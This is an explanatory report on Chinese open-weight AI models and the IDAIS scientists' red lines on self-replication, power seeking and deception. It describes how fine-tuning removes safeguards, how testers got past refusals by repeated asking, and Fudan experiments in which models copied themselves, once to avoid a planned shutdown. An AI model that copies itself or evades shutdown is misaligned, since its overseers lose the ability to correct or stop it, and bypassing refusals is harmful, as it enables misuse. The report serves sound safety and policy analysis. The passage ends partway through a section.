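# Chinese open-weight AI models and Chinese scientists' red lines on loss of control

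## Open weights, loss of control and China's place in open releases

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Since mid-2025, the most capable open-weight models have come mainly from Chinese companies. Since 2023, senior Chinese scientists, some of them heads of AI companies, have also signed international statements that no AI system should copy itself without approval, seek power or deceive its makers. Open release seems hard to reconcile with these statements, because a company that publishes a model gives up most of its means of correcting it later. How hard they are to reconcile depends on what a developer releases, what "loss of control" covers, what Chinese officials mean by the words translated as "safety" and "controllable", and how capable the published models are.

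### What a developer hands over

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and they then determine what it produces in response to any input. In the Stanford University policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) place releases on a gradient, from models that never leave the company to models that anyone may download under various licences. Few developers also share the training data and code, so companies and officials usually apply the term "open source" to models released with open weights and little else.

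Users of a closed model send their requests to the company's computers, so the company can monitor those requests, block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model overnight. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it offline, without their data leaving the building, and it will stay the same for as long as they keep the file. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own examples. A law firm might do this to teach a model its house style.

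The same procedure removes safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training only changes the weights, and further training can reverse it. Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model in a way that resists tampering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim instalment of the International AI Safety Report, note that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo unlearning. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better, though they still call the protective techniques for open-weight models immature.

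Getting past a model's refusals often takes even less effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave two Chinese open-weight models hacking exercises in 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

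Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because other people have copies of the file. A developer can delete its page on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers post open models, and can post a corrected version, but it cannot delete or correct the copies on other sites and private disks. Chinese lawyers and scientists know this. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the problem in May 2026 at a roundtable that a court of the Supreme People's Court convened.

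Hardware puts some limit on who can run open-weight models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot published in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. A senior engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little because most people lack the computing power to run such models at a threatening scale. The engineer may be right about scale, but a single attempt costs little because people can rent the machines. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack cost about $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

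### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Misuse is harm that a person causes with a system that does what the person asks. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone wanted the outcome. A criminal who directs a model to break into a bank is misusing it, because the model is doing what the criminal wants. If an operator gives an AI agent a routine job and the agent, without being asked, copies itself to a second server so that the operator cannot shut it down, that is loss of control.

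Bengio and colleagues use a related distinction, between misuse and malfunction. Malfunction is much broader than loss of control, since it includes a chatbot getting a date wrong. Loss of control also comes in degrees, and the word "readily" matters a good deal in the definition. The signatories of the statements fear an agent that keeps running for weeks on machines nobody can find, not the nuisance of one that an administrator can stop within a minute.

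Releasing a model's weights increases the risk of misuse because more people get the capability, and they get it without the filters. It affects loss of control less directly. If a closed model turns out to deceive its users or evade its instructions, the company can retrain it or switch it off everywhere at once. With an open-weight model, each operator has to do this separately, and some will not hear of the problem or will not care. Self-copying is also easier for an open-weight model because it can download its own weights from a public website, while a closed model would first have to obtain them from a guarded server.

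Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Someone may remove the training that keeps a model obedient, or tell an agent to spread, and then be unable to regain control of it. Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

Publishing a model's weights is not in itself a loss of control. A downloaded model that follows its operator's instructions is still under human control, but the operator controls it instead of the developer. Open weights also help researchers study these dangers, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to a model's internals. The argument about self-copying matters only if the published models can copy themselves, which experiments can test.

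### Anquan and "controllable"

English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for attackers and hostile states. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, *anquan* (安全). When Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers saw a change of priorities, but the two names are nearly identical in everyday Chinese.

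A translator of a Chinese policy text therefore has to render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security", and either choice can mislead. To an English reader, "AI safety" suggests that officials are worried about machines escaping human control, while "AI security" suggests that the text is about hackers, censorship or the rivalry with the United States. The Chinese word may cover all of these at once. The title of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, for example, uses *anquan*, so readers cannot tell from the English word "Safety" which risks its drafters put first.

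"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) causes even more confusion because it doesn't specify who has control. In Chinese technology policy it often appears in set phrases such as 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", where the concern is reliance on a foreign supplier. Elsewhere it means that people can steer or stop the machine.

For open weights, these two senses can conflict. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing's idea of national security includes sovereignty and economic development. A ministry, bank or army that depends on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can lose the service at any moment. If it holds the weights, it can run the model offline and fine-tune it on classified material. An open-weight model is in this sense more controllable than a closed one, but it is less controllable by the standard of the scientists' statements because nobody can recall it. At the roundtable,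 Gu Lingyun warned that published weights escape oversight, but also described open weights as digital infrastructure relevant to sovereignty.

When a Chinese document endorses both open source and "safe, controllable AI", the English wording alone cannot show that "controllable" refers to preventing a runaway system. The surrounding sentences are better evidence. Mention of human intervention or shutdown suggests that meaning, while mention of chips, suppliers and self-reliance suggests control over the technology supply.

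### How DeepSeek's R1 changed the field

Chinese firms were publishing model weights well before 2025. In the months after ChatGPT appeared, many of them built on Llama, the American company Meta's family of open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, lists open models from Alibaba and the start-up 01.AI as early as autumn 2023. But several of the larger developers kept their best models closed.

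In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. R1 was good enough and cheap enough to run that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock-market history. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Its V3 model, released a month earlier, had limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Alibaba also loosened its terms, releasing Qwen3 under a broad licence after restricting some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research.

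Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, had a closed flagship model in 2024. In an interview that Cheung and Wang cite, Li Zixuan, a product director there, said R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from paid access. He added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so openness was the only way into that market.

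Baidu's chief executive had been among the most vocal defenders of closed models in China, but Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models with open weights in June 2025. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* lists Baidu and Moonshot among the firms that moved from mostly closed to open releases between February and July of that year. The evidence that DeepSeek's R1 prompted these two firms to change is mainly the timing. Alibaba was already releasing open models, so R1 can at most have sped it up. By the end of July, the software developer Simon Willison thought it undeniable that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese laboratories.

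### Downloads, derivatives and rankings

Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41%, the largest of any country. The difference between 17% and 41% is not reliable evidence of growth, because about half of all downloads on the site go to models from individuals and groups with no clear home country, and the two calculations may treat these downloads differently.

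Alibaba's Qwen is by far the largest part of the Chinese lead. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months, along with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba counted its own downloads, and over a different period, so the ratio between these figures means little.

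Derivatives, the modified versions of a model that other people publish, allow a fairer comparison if the counts come from a single source. Alibaba claims over 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448, which is about half Alibaba's figure but still 2.6 times Meta's total and well above Google's 82,506. The third-largest source in the same count is a community account that specialises in repackaging models, so many derivatives are probably only compressed copies. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot had seen limited adoption compared with Qwen.

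Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for two years adds one to the count, while an automated system that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, people run open models on their own machines, so nobody knows the full extent of their use.

Rankings by capability also favour Chinese developers. In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers. The French company Mistral had the only other non-Chinese entry in the top 25, and Meta had none.

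For most of the same 25 models, Meinhardt and colleagues also give scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many test results into one index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking led with 66, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 had 62. But gpt-oss-120b came next with 59, ahead of every other Chinese model with a score, and Mistral's entry had 40. The Chinese lead that month was therefore much smaller on tests than in users' votes. A combined score does not show how a model behaves when nobody is supervising it. Meta is a somewhat weaker competitor in open models than it was. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an online service, although Rai notes that Meta and Nvidia both released new open models in the summer.

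### How far behind the closed models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers identified the strongest open-weight model then available and counted back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

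The test was lenient because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When the researchers required it to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. They add that the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so these estimates do not show open models catching up in general capability.

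AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking skills by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks. In longer exercises, which involved a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks. AISI also warns that its estimate of the lag cannot support conclusions about other capabilities, or predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

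Later tests suggest that they had not yet done so. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's newer model Kimi K3 soon after its release in July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber evaluations. CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure does not prove that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason to doubt that the narrowing AISI saw is a settled trend. All of these tests measure skill, so they do not show whether a model four months behind in hacking is more or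 less likely than frontier models to deceive its operator or copy itself.

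## The dialogue statements and the Chinese scientists who signed them

The scientists' statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Four people started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, and each of the five so far has ended with a signed statement. The statements are recommendations, mostly to governments. They have no legal force and do not commit the signatories' universities or companies to anything.

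### Oxford, October 2023

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to IDAIS, they called for coordinated global action on "uncontrolled frontier AI development" ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day).

The Oxford signatories recommended compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also proposed red lines that would require shutting down any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. The best-known open-weight models at the time were Meta's, so these measures would have mainly affected an American company.

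### The five Beijing red lines

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the list that the Venice signatories later built on. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, and the signatories expected to add more:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
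2. Power seeking: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."
3. Assisting weapon development: AI systems should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and they should not breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: an AI system should not "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
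5. Deception: an AI system should not "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

The verbs in this list determine what a tester has to measure. A system crosses the replication line if it can copy itself, even if it never does. A laboratory can test for this by giving the model a computer, access to its own weights and an instruction to make a working copy. The cyberattack and deception lines also depend on ability, but the power-seeking line depends on what the system does. A model that could take over a company's servers but never tries has not crossed it. A tester therefore has to watch how the model behaves when nobody has told it to seek power, then decide whether any power it gained was "undue". The weapons line depends mostly on how much help a person gets.

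The phrase "explicit human approval and assistance" makes such a test open to dispute. A researcher who tells a model to copy itself has approved the copying, so a critic could object that the experiment doesn't test copying without approval. One answer is that approval doesn't add to the model's skill, so a model that can do the whole job alone when asked can also do it unasked, though the critic is right that the test doesn't show whether it would.

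Whether a system is "able" to copy itself also depends on whether it can access its own weights. Publishing the weights makes that easy, so release alone could move a model from the permitted side of the line to the forbidden side. The signatories did not specify whether a model should be judged with or without that access.

### Distribution and broad access

None of the five red lines mentions publication. The Beijing signatories addressed it later in the statement, under governance, where they asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". They also called for measures against the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies and for "broad access to the benefits of AI technologies".

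A supporter of open weights and an opponent could both sign that. The supporter can point out that a free model gives people broader access than any paid service, especially in poorer countries. The opponent can reply that making a model free to download also spreads any dangerous capabilities it has. Their disagreement depends on which models count as "the most dangerous", and the Beijing text sets no threshold. Access and non-proliferation don't conflict for a model that can do none of the five forbidden things. If a model can do any of them, the signatories wanted a government to be able to stop it from spreading, which for open weights means acting before publication.

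Their main enforcement proposal is poorly suited to open-weight models. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met common standards. That would put pressure on a company that sells an AI service abroad, but it would have less effect on a free download, which crosses borders without a sale. A developer that also sells access, as Zhipu does, would still risk losing foreign sales.

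### Venice and Shanghai

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) came out of the Venice meeting that September. The signatories asked frontier developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be about to cross a line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to write a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, as engineers in other dangerous industries already do. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

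The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), differs slightly from the English on when a safety case is needed. The English summary calls for one "prior to deploying" a model above the threshold, while the Chinese summary calls for one when the model exceeds the threshold and doesn't mention deployment. This is probably just loose translation, because both versions later mention audits before deployment. The timing matters for open weights, though, because a safety case made after publication comes too late to restrict who can get the model.

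Neither the Beijing nor the Venice text mentions open weights or open source. The Venice signatories seem to have had a hosted service in mind. Their post-deployment suggestions include continuous automated checks on a model's behaviour and a safe shutdown if someone runs it in an unintended environment, and both are much easier for a company that runs the model itself.

Another part of the Venice statement favours openness. The signatories wanted research into verification, meaning methods that let one state check safety claims made by a developer or by another state. Closed models are difficult to check because the developer has to give inspectors access. Any government can download an open-weight model and repeat the developer's tests without asking permission. But it can't see how the developer trained the model unless the training data and code are public too.

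The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, addressed deception. According to IDAIS, the signatories stated that some existing systems already showed both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' attempts at control. This combines what a model can do with what it tends to do, which the Beijing list had treated as separate kinds of test. The signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after deployment. They also wanted red lines with compliance that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and more research into systems that are safe by design.

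### London and open weights

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell met again at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains their full statement in Chinese and English. The statement is mainly about misuse. The signatories warned that AI was putting cyberattack capabilities that used to require a state's resources within reach of terrorist groups and lone individuals, and that the same was happening more slowly in biology. They expected people with very limited means and no state backing to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

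Open weights appear in three passages. In the part on cyberattacks, the signatories ask governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. They want a legal compact for this, not only voluntary promises. They consider delay particularly important for frontier open-weight models because releasing them is irreversible. The Chinese version describes these more concretely as models that nobody can recall once they are released.

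The other two passages are about biology. The signatories describe the safeguards built into current models as fragile and routinely bypassed, above all in open-weight models. They advise developers of closed models to strengthen refusals, check users' identities and monitor use. They advise developers of open-weight models to filter high-risk biological knowledge out of the training data. The signatories call filtering one of the few measures available for open weights and concede that it is "not a durable standalone solution", though it may slow proliferation while researchers look for something better.

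Filtering suits biology because a model can know very little about designing pathogens and still be useful for nearly everything else. There is no obvious material to filter out to prevent self-copying, because renting a server, moving files and starting a program are ordinary skills for a coding assistant, and companies compete to make their models better at them. Filtering could therefore help with the red line on weapons while doing almost nothing about the one on self-replication.

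The London signatories argued for delaying the release of weights, without asking anyone to stop publishing them, because of what people will do with a model. They mentioned loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead, but didn't connect it to open weights. Recent measurements partly support their case for delay. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking skill. If so, some of the capabilities the signatories feared could become available to download within the one year their forecast covers.

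### Four demands applied to a downloadable model

If a company plans to publish the weights of a model that exceeds an early-warning threshold, the statements together call for it to register the model, allow an evaluation before release, monitor the model afterwards and prove that the model will not cross the red lines.

Registration is the easiest of these. The company knows how much computing power it used and how the model scored in tests, and it can file both before releasing the model. Registering the copies, as the Oxford signatories wanted, isn't realistic when a popular model has many thousands of published derivatives and an unknown number of private ones. A government would know that the model existed but not who was running it. If it later judged the model dangerous, it could order domestic websites to delete the file and domestic cloud companies to stop running it. This would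 deter casual users but wouldn't affect copies abroad.

The company can also arrange an evaluation before release, but this has to be harsher than the evaluation of a closed model. Testers must assume that some users will remove the refusals, fine-tune the model and connect it to other software, so they have to try all of this themselves. Even a careful result can go out of date, because someone may build better tools a year later that let the model do a task it failed in the laboratory. The publisher can then test the model again and issue a warning, but can't withdraw access as the owner of a closed model could.

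Monitoring after release is mostly impossible. The developer can watch its own paid service, power companies and hospitals can report that they have installed the model, and victims can report incidents to a central database, but none of this reveals what happens on a private machine. The developer could supply the automatic shutdown from the Venice statement as software, but an operator could delete it. Identity checks, which the London signatories recommend for the models most capable of cyberattacks, also fail because anyone who passes the check can give the model file to people who haven't.

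A staged release would keep some of the benefits of monitoring. The company could run the model as a closed service for several months, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. The delay that the London signatories propose would leave time for this. But the company would only learn how customers use the unmodified model under supervision, and the greater worry with open weights is that people will modify the model and use it unsupervised.

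Open-weight models do worst on the requirement for proof. The Beijing signatories want developers to show "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Once a company has published the weights, it can no longer rely on filters, monitoring or an off switch, so it must show that the model itself is too weak to copy itself or carry out a serious cyberattack, whatever anyone does to it. This is easy for a small model, but nobody has a reliable way to do it for a model near the frontier, because users can undo the safeguards. Showing that a model will not seek power is harder still, because a fine-tuned model's behavior depends partly on the person who fine-tuned it.

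Taken literally, the demands permit the open release of models that are demonstrably too weak to cross the lines. A capable model would have to stay closed until someone could make the same argument for it. It is difficult to decide when a model has become capable enough to cross the lines, and a company about to release one has an obvious interest in concluding that it hasn't.

### The Chinese signatories

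The table groups the signatories who work in China by their main role. For the first four meetings, it follows the lists on a copy of the IDAIS website, but adds Zhang Ya-Qin to the Venice list because Tsinghua University reported that he attended the meeting and agreed to the statement. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang, so the table lists only those two.

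| Role | Signatory and position | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | All five |
| | Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua; former president of Baidu | All five |
| | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| | Yang Yaodong, Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| | He Tianxing, Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai |
| | Xu Wei, Tsinghua | Shanghai |
| | Pan Xudong, Fudan University | Shanghai |
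| Policy figures | Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister, now at Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| | Xue Lan, Tsinghua, scholar of AI governance | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| | Gao Qiqi, Fudan, scholar of international relations | Shanghai |
| | Brian Tse, head of the consultancy Concordia AI | Shanghai |
| State-backed institutes | Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing (all three); Oxford (Zhang); Venice (Zhang and Wang) |
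| | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao and Fu Jie, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice (Lu and Yang); Shanghai (Lu and Fu) |
| | Wei Kai and Hu Naying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Shanghai |
| Company leaders | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu | Beijing |
| | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu and professor at Tsinghua | Venice |
| | Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance | Beijing |
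| | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun | Shanghai |
| | Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| | Edward Tian, investor and chairman of AsiaInfo | Beijing |

Tsinghua dominates the list. Several of the academics have close ties to government or business, so the division into roles is rough. Tang Jie, for instance, is a professor whose company publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. The two state-backed laboratories, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also publish open models.

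Company leaders have signed less consistently than the academics. Tian Tian is the only company leader who signed twice, and Zhipu's two signatures came from different people at meetings six months apart. A single signature is therefore not good evidence of a company's lasting position. Tang does seem to have stayed interested, since Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists him among the initial supporters of that separate appeal. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Tencent appears on the first four lists.

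The Beijing statement also calls on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. By signing it, company leaders Zhang Peng and Li Hang endorsed a target for their own industry that they could have met without waiting for government action.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are also among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, describes CnAISDA as China's own AI safety institute in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, although the association had already presented itself in Paris that February, around the AI Action Summit.

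The Chinese association is only partly comparable to Britain's AISI. AISI is part of a government department and tests models, while the association links existing universities and research institutes and has no known power to stop a company from publishing a model. It does give three of the signatories a recognised position from which to speak for Chinese AI safety research abroad and advise officials at home.

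There is some evidence that officials listen, though most of it comes from the organisers. IDAIS reported that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines in Beijing. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the announcement that quotes him, names no such regulation. Zhang helped found the dialogues and has reason to think well of their influence, so his claim needs checking against the Chinese documents.

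### What signatories have said about open models

The signatories' best-known warnings are about very capable AI in general. MIRI quotes Yao's June 2025 prediction that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. At the end of April 2026, Xue Lan spoke at a meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes the meeting as a joint warning by scholars from both countries. According to MIRI, Xue complained there that existing agreements on AI were fragmented.

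None of the remarks by these three in MIRI's collection mentions open weights. MIRI chose the remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI, so we can infer little from the omission about what the three think of open release. Their warnings are not arguments against open release, since a person can believe both that superintelligence might kill everyone and that today's open models are harmless.

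Fu Ying defended openness as a safety measure on a panel with Bengio in Paris in February 2025, shortly before the summit there. According to the BBC, she argued that open-source AI gives people a better chance of finding and solving problems, and that the secrecy of the large American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT, whose maker had not shared its code.

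By then Fu and Bengio had both signed the Beijing and Venice statements, accepting the same red lines despite their disagreement about open release. Fu's argument is compatible with those red lines. If hidden flaws in closed models are the greater danger, then publishing a model lets thousands of outsiders check whether it crosses a line. Bengio objects that some of those outsiders want to exploit what they find, and they already have a copy of the model.

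Fu's case is stronger for finding problems than for fixing them. A university laboratory can discover a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and may find it sooner than the developer would. But a corrected version doesn't replace the copies already in use. A closed model is easier to fix if the company has noticed the flaw and wants to fix it. Which is safer depends on whether undetected flaws or unrepaired copies do more harm, and that may change as models become more capable.

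## Chinese tests of open-weight models against the red lines

Fu Ying's case for openness depends on outsiders testing the models they download. Two groups in Shanghai have tested such models against the red lines and reached different conclusions. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that two ordinary open-weight models had already crossed the red line on self-replication. Seven months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models, including both of Fudan's, and found that none had crossed any red line. Signatories of the dialogue statements worked on both projects. Pan Xudong, first author of the Fudan papers, and Lu Chaochao, a co-author of the laboratory's latest technical report, both signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025.

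### The Fudan copying experiments

A language model only produces text. To make it act, researchers connect it to an agent scaffold, a program that repeatedly runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results until the model signals that the task is finished. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) connected Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B to the same scaffold. They told each system to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then did not intervene.

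A trial counted as a success if, at the end, a second AI system was running that could do everything the first could and could keep running without it. Both the model and the program around it had to be running, so copying the files was not enough. The researchers ran ten trials on each system and reset the machine after each one. Qwen succeeded nine times and Llama five, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

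Neither model refused the task in any trial, and the researchers suspect that the developers never trained them to refuse it. Some trials failed because the models were not capable enough. In three runs Llama had no workable plan, and in some runs it started a dummy server and treated that as its "brain". One system diagnosed a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the process running its own model, which ended the attempt.

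The researchers chose open-weight models because a system with its own weights on disk can make an independent copy, which the developer cannot switch off. An agent built on a closed model might copy its scaffold, but the copy would still send every request to the developer's servers, and the developer could cut off the original and the copy at once.

In a follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models from nine families, ranging from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. Fifteen came from Chinese developers. This time each system had 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size, to set up its copy in an isolated compartment of the server. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered.

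Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on the French company Mistral's largest model and on Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30%, and a model of that size runs on a mid-range personal computer. This weakens the Zhipu engineer's argument that most people lack the hardware to do harm with an open-weight model, at least for this capability.

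Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may still be capable of success. A system that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten trials about 6% of the time, so ten failures are weaker evidence of inability than one clean success is of ability.

Stronger models were better at copying themselves. The correlation between success rate and score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, was 0.69, and no model scoring below 39 succeeded. All 32 models date from January 2025 or earlier. If the relation still holds, the much stronger open-weight models of 2026 should pass the Fudan test easily. If nearly every new model passes, the test would do little to help a government decide which ones to hold back.

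### How much the researchers supplied

The Fudan team told the systems to copy themselves, so their main trials don't test copying without approval. Pan and colleagues tried to address this in a follow-up paper. They gave a system an unrelated task in an environment that revealed a human plan to shut it down, and they report runs in which it copied itself elsewhere without being told to. These runs are their best evidence of unapproved copying. They show that it can happen in a scenario designed to encourage it, but its frequency in ordinary use could be very different.

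In a similar scenario in the first paper, Pan and colleagues report that a system avoided shutdown by replicating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had added code that caught the shutdown signal and ordered the system to copy itself. They say a bad actor could do this, which would make it misuse, at least to begin with.

In the sequel, the team also put the credentials for the target machine in the task description, and that machine already had a suitable processor. A model acting alone would have to find or rent a computer, pay for it, and keep the owner from noticing. In a pilot for the first paper, a system copied itself to another machine over a local network. For safety, the researchers ran the repeat trials on one isolated machine, so the 50% and 90% success rates are for copying within a single computer.

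OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues think the companies didn't draw out their models' full abilities, and complain that they published too little detail about their scaffolds for others to check. The Fudan scaffold made the model plan three steps ahead and state what was still missing, which may well have helped. Since the models Fudan tested ranked below the companies' models on public leaderboards, the difference in results probably comes from the set-up.

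Yet the tasks also differed. According to the comparison in the Fudan paper, OpenAI's tests involved a Bitcoin wallet, and those of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, involved Amazon's commercial cloud. Gaining access in those tests was probably harder than it is with credentials already in hand. But the AI system only had to install a different, smaller open model, whereas at Fudan it had to reproduce itself, so that the copy could in principle copy itself again.

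The Fudan researchers deleted each copy when its trial ended, so their tests don't show whether a copy would last. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark with two scales, one for the ability to make a running copy and one for persistence. It counts a system as self-replicating only if its copying can persist and also work across different computing environments. The paper describes its definitions as the first formal ones, although the Fudan team had published a working definition six months earlier. The persistence scale is the more useful addition, because the signatories fear a system that people can't get rid of.

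### Yellow and red lines in the Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and a second edition in July 2026. They wanted developers of general-purpose models to adopt it. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model may be approaching a red line.

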